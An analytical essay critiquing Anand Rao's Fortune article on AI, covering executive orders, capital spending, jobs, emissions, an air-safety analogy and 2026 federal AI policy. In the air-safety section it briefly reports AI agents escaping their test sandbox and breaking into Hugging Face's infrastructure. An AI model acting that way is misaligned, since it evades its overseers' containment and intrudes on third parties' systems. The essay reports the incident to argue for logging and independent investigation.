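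His summary of the orders is also inaccurate. He writes that they make it easier to build AI infrastructure, speed up permits by removing oversight that Trump considered onerous, and promote exports. The first two items describe a single order, on permits for data centres. He leaves out the order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (Arnold & Porter, *America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). It directs federal agencies to buy language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral", according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*.

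This omission weakens his claim that the industry is, for the most part, "totally unfettered". A company that wants to sell a language model to the government now has to meet a condition on how the model answers questions. A government that can set that condition could also use its buying power to demand tests for safety or bias. The permitting order concerns the construction of data centres, so it is relevant to Rao's worry about pollution but not to whether a model is safe to use.

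Rao doesn't mention the AI Action Plan that the administration released with the orders. The plan has more than 100 recommendations, according to CSIS's *Experts React* (2025), and some address his concerns. It bolsters workforce development, as Government Technology's *Reactions Are Mixed as Trump Unveils AI Action Plan* notes. The advocacy group Public Knowledge argues in *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* that the plan gives tech companies free rein and ignores climate risks, but credits it with supporting research on AI interpretability, control and security.

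The administration has a serious case for its approach. It wants American dominance in AI to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" (Brookings, *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, 2025). If another country built the leading models, American rules would have less influence over the AI that most people used. The International Center for Law & Economics argues on economic grounds for applying existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI, and for gathering evidence before adding new rules whose costs might be impossible to reverse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* welcomes the plan as "a breath of fresh air" compared with Biden's order and the EU AI Act.

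These arguments work better for some policies than for others. Faster permits help American companies build, but waiting for evidence, as Engrav also advised, is risky when a harm is irreversible or when only companies hold the evidence. Rao could have made this objection, but instead he calls the race dangerous without saying what would happen if the United States slowed down and China didn't.

### Spending, jobs and training

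Rao wrote that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $320 billion on AI in 2025. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the four companies' total capital spending for 2025 at about $410 billion. By October 2026, their plans for 2026 came to as much as $740 billion, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Not all of that is for AI, but Rao was right about the direction of spending.

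His other examples show how lopsided the race is. India's national AI programme has about $1.3 billion for five years. The four American companies, at $320 billion a year, would spend that in a day and a half. But large spending isn't a harm in itself. Rao says the return is hard to predict, which is mainly a problem for investors. To show that it is a problem for everyone else, he needs a further argument, perhaps that companies with so much money at stake will be tempted to release products before they are ready.

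On jobs, Rao says the industry is short of trained people, but also that demand for software engineers has fallen by 34% since a peak in 2021. Both could be true if companies now want skills that many engineers lack. But he doesn't name the report behind the 34%, and hiring was booming in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, so some fall was likely even without AI. For example, if job adverts had risen from 100 to 160 during the boom, a 34% drop would leave them at about 106, still higher than where they began.

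Figures from 2026 suggest that the worry was reasonable but don't establish whether AI was the cause. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) covers a study that found US white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause. Because they counted all white-collar work, their figures can't confirm Rao's number for software engineers.

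Rao tells companies that they will always need skilled engineers, and that those that even consider replacing people with AI are "headed towards oblivion". "Always" was a bold claim in 2025, and it is bolder now that AI agents can often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day. His advice is also hard to reconcile with his warning of an employment crisis. If replacing people ruined companies, they would soon stop, and there would be no crisis.

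The danger is that companies sometimes profit from replacing people. Suppose a company employs ten engineers at $150,000 each, and an AI tool that costs $100,000 a year lets six of them do the same work. Dismissing the other four saves the company $500,000 a year. Those four bear the loss, so appealing to the company's own interest is unlikely to help them. Rao's 2024 position was stronger on this point because he wanted social policy and regulation to steer AI towards augmentation. In *Fortune*, he leaves that to the companies.

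His argument about training has a similar weakness. He cites a study by the recruitment firm Randstad in which just over a third of employees had received any AI training in the past year, and only 29% of workers with AI skills were women. He then calls companies' spending on training "totally wasteful" because its return is unpredictable. But training with an unpredictable return can still be worthwhile, and Rao presumably agrees, since he teaches executives himself. He may have meant that AI skills go out of date quickly, but that is a good reason to teach people how to test and judge AI systems in general, rather than not teach them at all.

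### Emissions

Rao's main figure on emissions was out of date when his article appeared. He wrote that Microsoft had "announced recently" that its carbon dioxide emissions were up nearly 30% since 2020. According to the World Economic Forum (2024), Microsoft announced this in May 2024, which was 15 months before his article. Çelebi (2025) reported a newer figure of 23.4% in June 2025 in *Microsoft's clean energy efforts can't keep up with its data growth*.

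Rao also writes that oil and gas power Microsoft's data centres, but electricity is only part of the problem. According to Çelebi, indirect sources such as raw materials and supply chains made up 97% of the company's emissions in its 2024 financial year. The share is so high partly because Microsoft takes credit in its accounts for the clean power it buys. Even so, cleaner electricity alone wouldn't remove the emissions from making the concrete, steel and chips for data centres.

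The trend supports him. According to the World Economic Forum's *How tech giants can scale AI without breaking their climate commitments* (2025), data centres will double their electricity use by 2030 to nearly 1,000 terawatt-hours, more than Japan consumes in a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects fossil fuels to provide over half of data centres' energy until 2030, producing more than 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide annually. Microsoft, Google and Meta have promised to reach net zero by 2030, and Amazon by 2040, but their emissions are still rising.

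However, "catastrophe" is too strong a word for the effect on the climate. The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts emissions from data centres' electricity use at around 180 million tonnes a year, about 0.5% of the 35,000 million tonnes the world produces by burning fuel. At 300 million tonnes, the share would be about 0.9%.

Rao also grants that AI has benefits. He says, without giving a source, that it has improved the accuracy of weather forecasting models by 30%. He also says it could cut global carbon dioxide emissions by 4% by 2030. He attributes the 4% to a World Economic Forum report, but it matches a finding in PwC's *How AI can enable a Sustainable Future*, a 2019 study prepared for Microsoft. The study's acknowledgements list "Anand Rao (PwC US)" as a member of the project team. The Forum may have repeated the figure, and Rao may not have noticed where it came from. But if he was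 citing his own team's work for a company that sells AI, readers should have been told.

The 4% is also the top of a range that starts at 1.5%. PwC's experts scored uses of AI in farming, energy, transport and water from −4 to +4 for their likely effects in 2030. The team converted the scores into percentage changes, with +1 meaning 17.5% in a gradual scenario and 25% in a more optimistic one. It then scaled these down for sectors and regions that would use less AI, and fed them into a model of the world economy. The model allows for side effects, such as people using more electricity when it gets cheaper. The 4% comes from the optimistic scenario, so it depends on informed guesses that predate the boom in generative AI, and on the spread of other technologies such as electric vehicles and smart meters.

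The low end of PwC's range is a saving of 0.9 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, three times the 300 million tonnes forecast for data centres. Savings that large would weaken Rao's case for alarm about emissions, but they may never happen, and most of the new data centres aren't needed to achieve them. A model that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid needs far less computing power than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

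### "Less about regulation"

After weighing the harms against the benefits, Rao asks whether unified global regulation could be a middle ground. He answers that "the cat is already out of the bag" because every country has AI, so he sees the matter as "less about regulation and more about using AI responsibly" while earning users' trust. He still wants "some regulation", combined with common sense and introduced at a pace society accepts.

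Rao's reason counts only against regulation that tries to stop AI from spreading, which is very hard once every country has it. A country can still regulate how people use AI within its borders, just as it sets speed limits for cars.

The rest of the article supports more regulation than he asks for. He describes a few giant companies racing one another, which he had given in 2024 as a reason to abandon a hands-off approach. A race also makes responsible use harder, because a company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to rivals that don't. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage.

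It is also unclear how society could set an acceptable pace without laws. Customers can refuse to use a chatbot they distrust, but employers could fully trust a company whose hiring software treats job applicants badly.

### The air-safety comparison

Rao uses air safety after the First World War as his model for AI. He writes that experts learned from early accidents, that the FAA was established in 1926, and that compulsory licences, certification and better aircraft eventually made flying the safest way to travel.

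The date is wrong. According to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, the Air Commerce Act of 1926 led to a new Aeronautics Branch within the Department of Commerce. An independent authority took over in 1938, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, and the agency got its present name in 1967.

The mistake doesn't ruin the comparison, but the missing decades show how slowly governments can learn from accidents. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. US air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, but the FAA's *Brief History* acknowledges that little had been done about the risk of midair collisions. Two more collisions, between civil and military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, and Congress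 created the new agency only after those.

This history also supports more regulation than Rao calls for. The first federal rules, issued on December 31, 1926, required licences for all aircraft in interstate commerce and for their pilots. Failing to apply could bring a $500 fine, according to the FAA. Aviation leaders had urged Congress to act because they believed the airplane couldn't reach its full commercial potential without federal action. Rao contrasts regulation with earning trust, but these leaders seem to have expected regulation to help them earn it.

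He adds that AI needs to be secure, "like a plane's black box". But a flight recorder is valuable mainly because it survives a crash and helps investigators explain it. That requires airlines to carry recorders and somebody independent to read them. Since 1967 the National Transportation Safety Board has investigated US air accidents, so the FAA, which writes the safety rules and runs air traffic control, doesn't have to judge its own mistakes. The equivalent for AI would be logs that companies must keep and an outside body with the right to inspect them.

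Some AI failures would suit this kind of investigation well. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, held an event in August 2026 after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. In one, OpenAI agents escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators could reconstruct such an incident from logs and recommend changes, much as they do after a crash. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours.

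Diffuse harms are harder to learn from because they don't look like accidents. An applicant turned away by biased hiring software sees only one rejection, which could have had a good reason. Very large harms, such as an attack with an engineered virus, may be too damaging to allow even once. For both kinds of harm, governments need something closer to aircraft certification, with tests before a product goes into use.

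### The order of June 2026

Existing agencies can do some of this testing. In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) use commercial aviation to argue that federal agencies' existing powers are the most effective way to govern AI in sectors they already regulate. The FAA can examine AI in a cockpit as part of the aircraft. But a general-purpose model might write emails, rank job applicants and find security holes in software, so it doesn't belong to any one sector.

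On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the procedure. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack or defend computer systems, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this procedure to create a compulsory licence.

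The administration believed that advanced AI strengthens the country but creates new security risks, and that overly burdensome rules would stifle the industry. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version of the order over fears for American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) recounts that the earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days for review, while some in the industry wanted 14. A 30-day review is a fairly small delay for a model that could help criminals break into hospitals or banks.

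The order gives Rao's argument some support, since an administration that had resisted regulation decided that the government should see certain models early. A few days before the signing, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) criticized a "disorienting pivot" away from light-touch policy. Yet the order is much weaker than the aviation rules Rao admires, because a developer can skip the review and still release its model, while an airline can't carry passengers in an uncertified plane. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so it doesn't address bias, lost jobs or emissions.

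The government has been less restrained than the order suggests. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing. If so, it lacks one of the strengths of aircraft certification, which is that manufacturers can read the standards they have to meet.

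Federal policy has moved further from Rao's position on the everyday harms he raised in 2024. Colorado has a law against algorithmic discrimination that could apply to hiring software. When Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, the Justice Department intervened, according to Pillsbury, following a White House order on a national AI policy framework.
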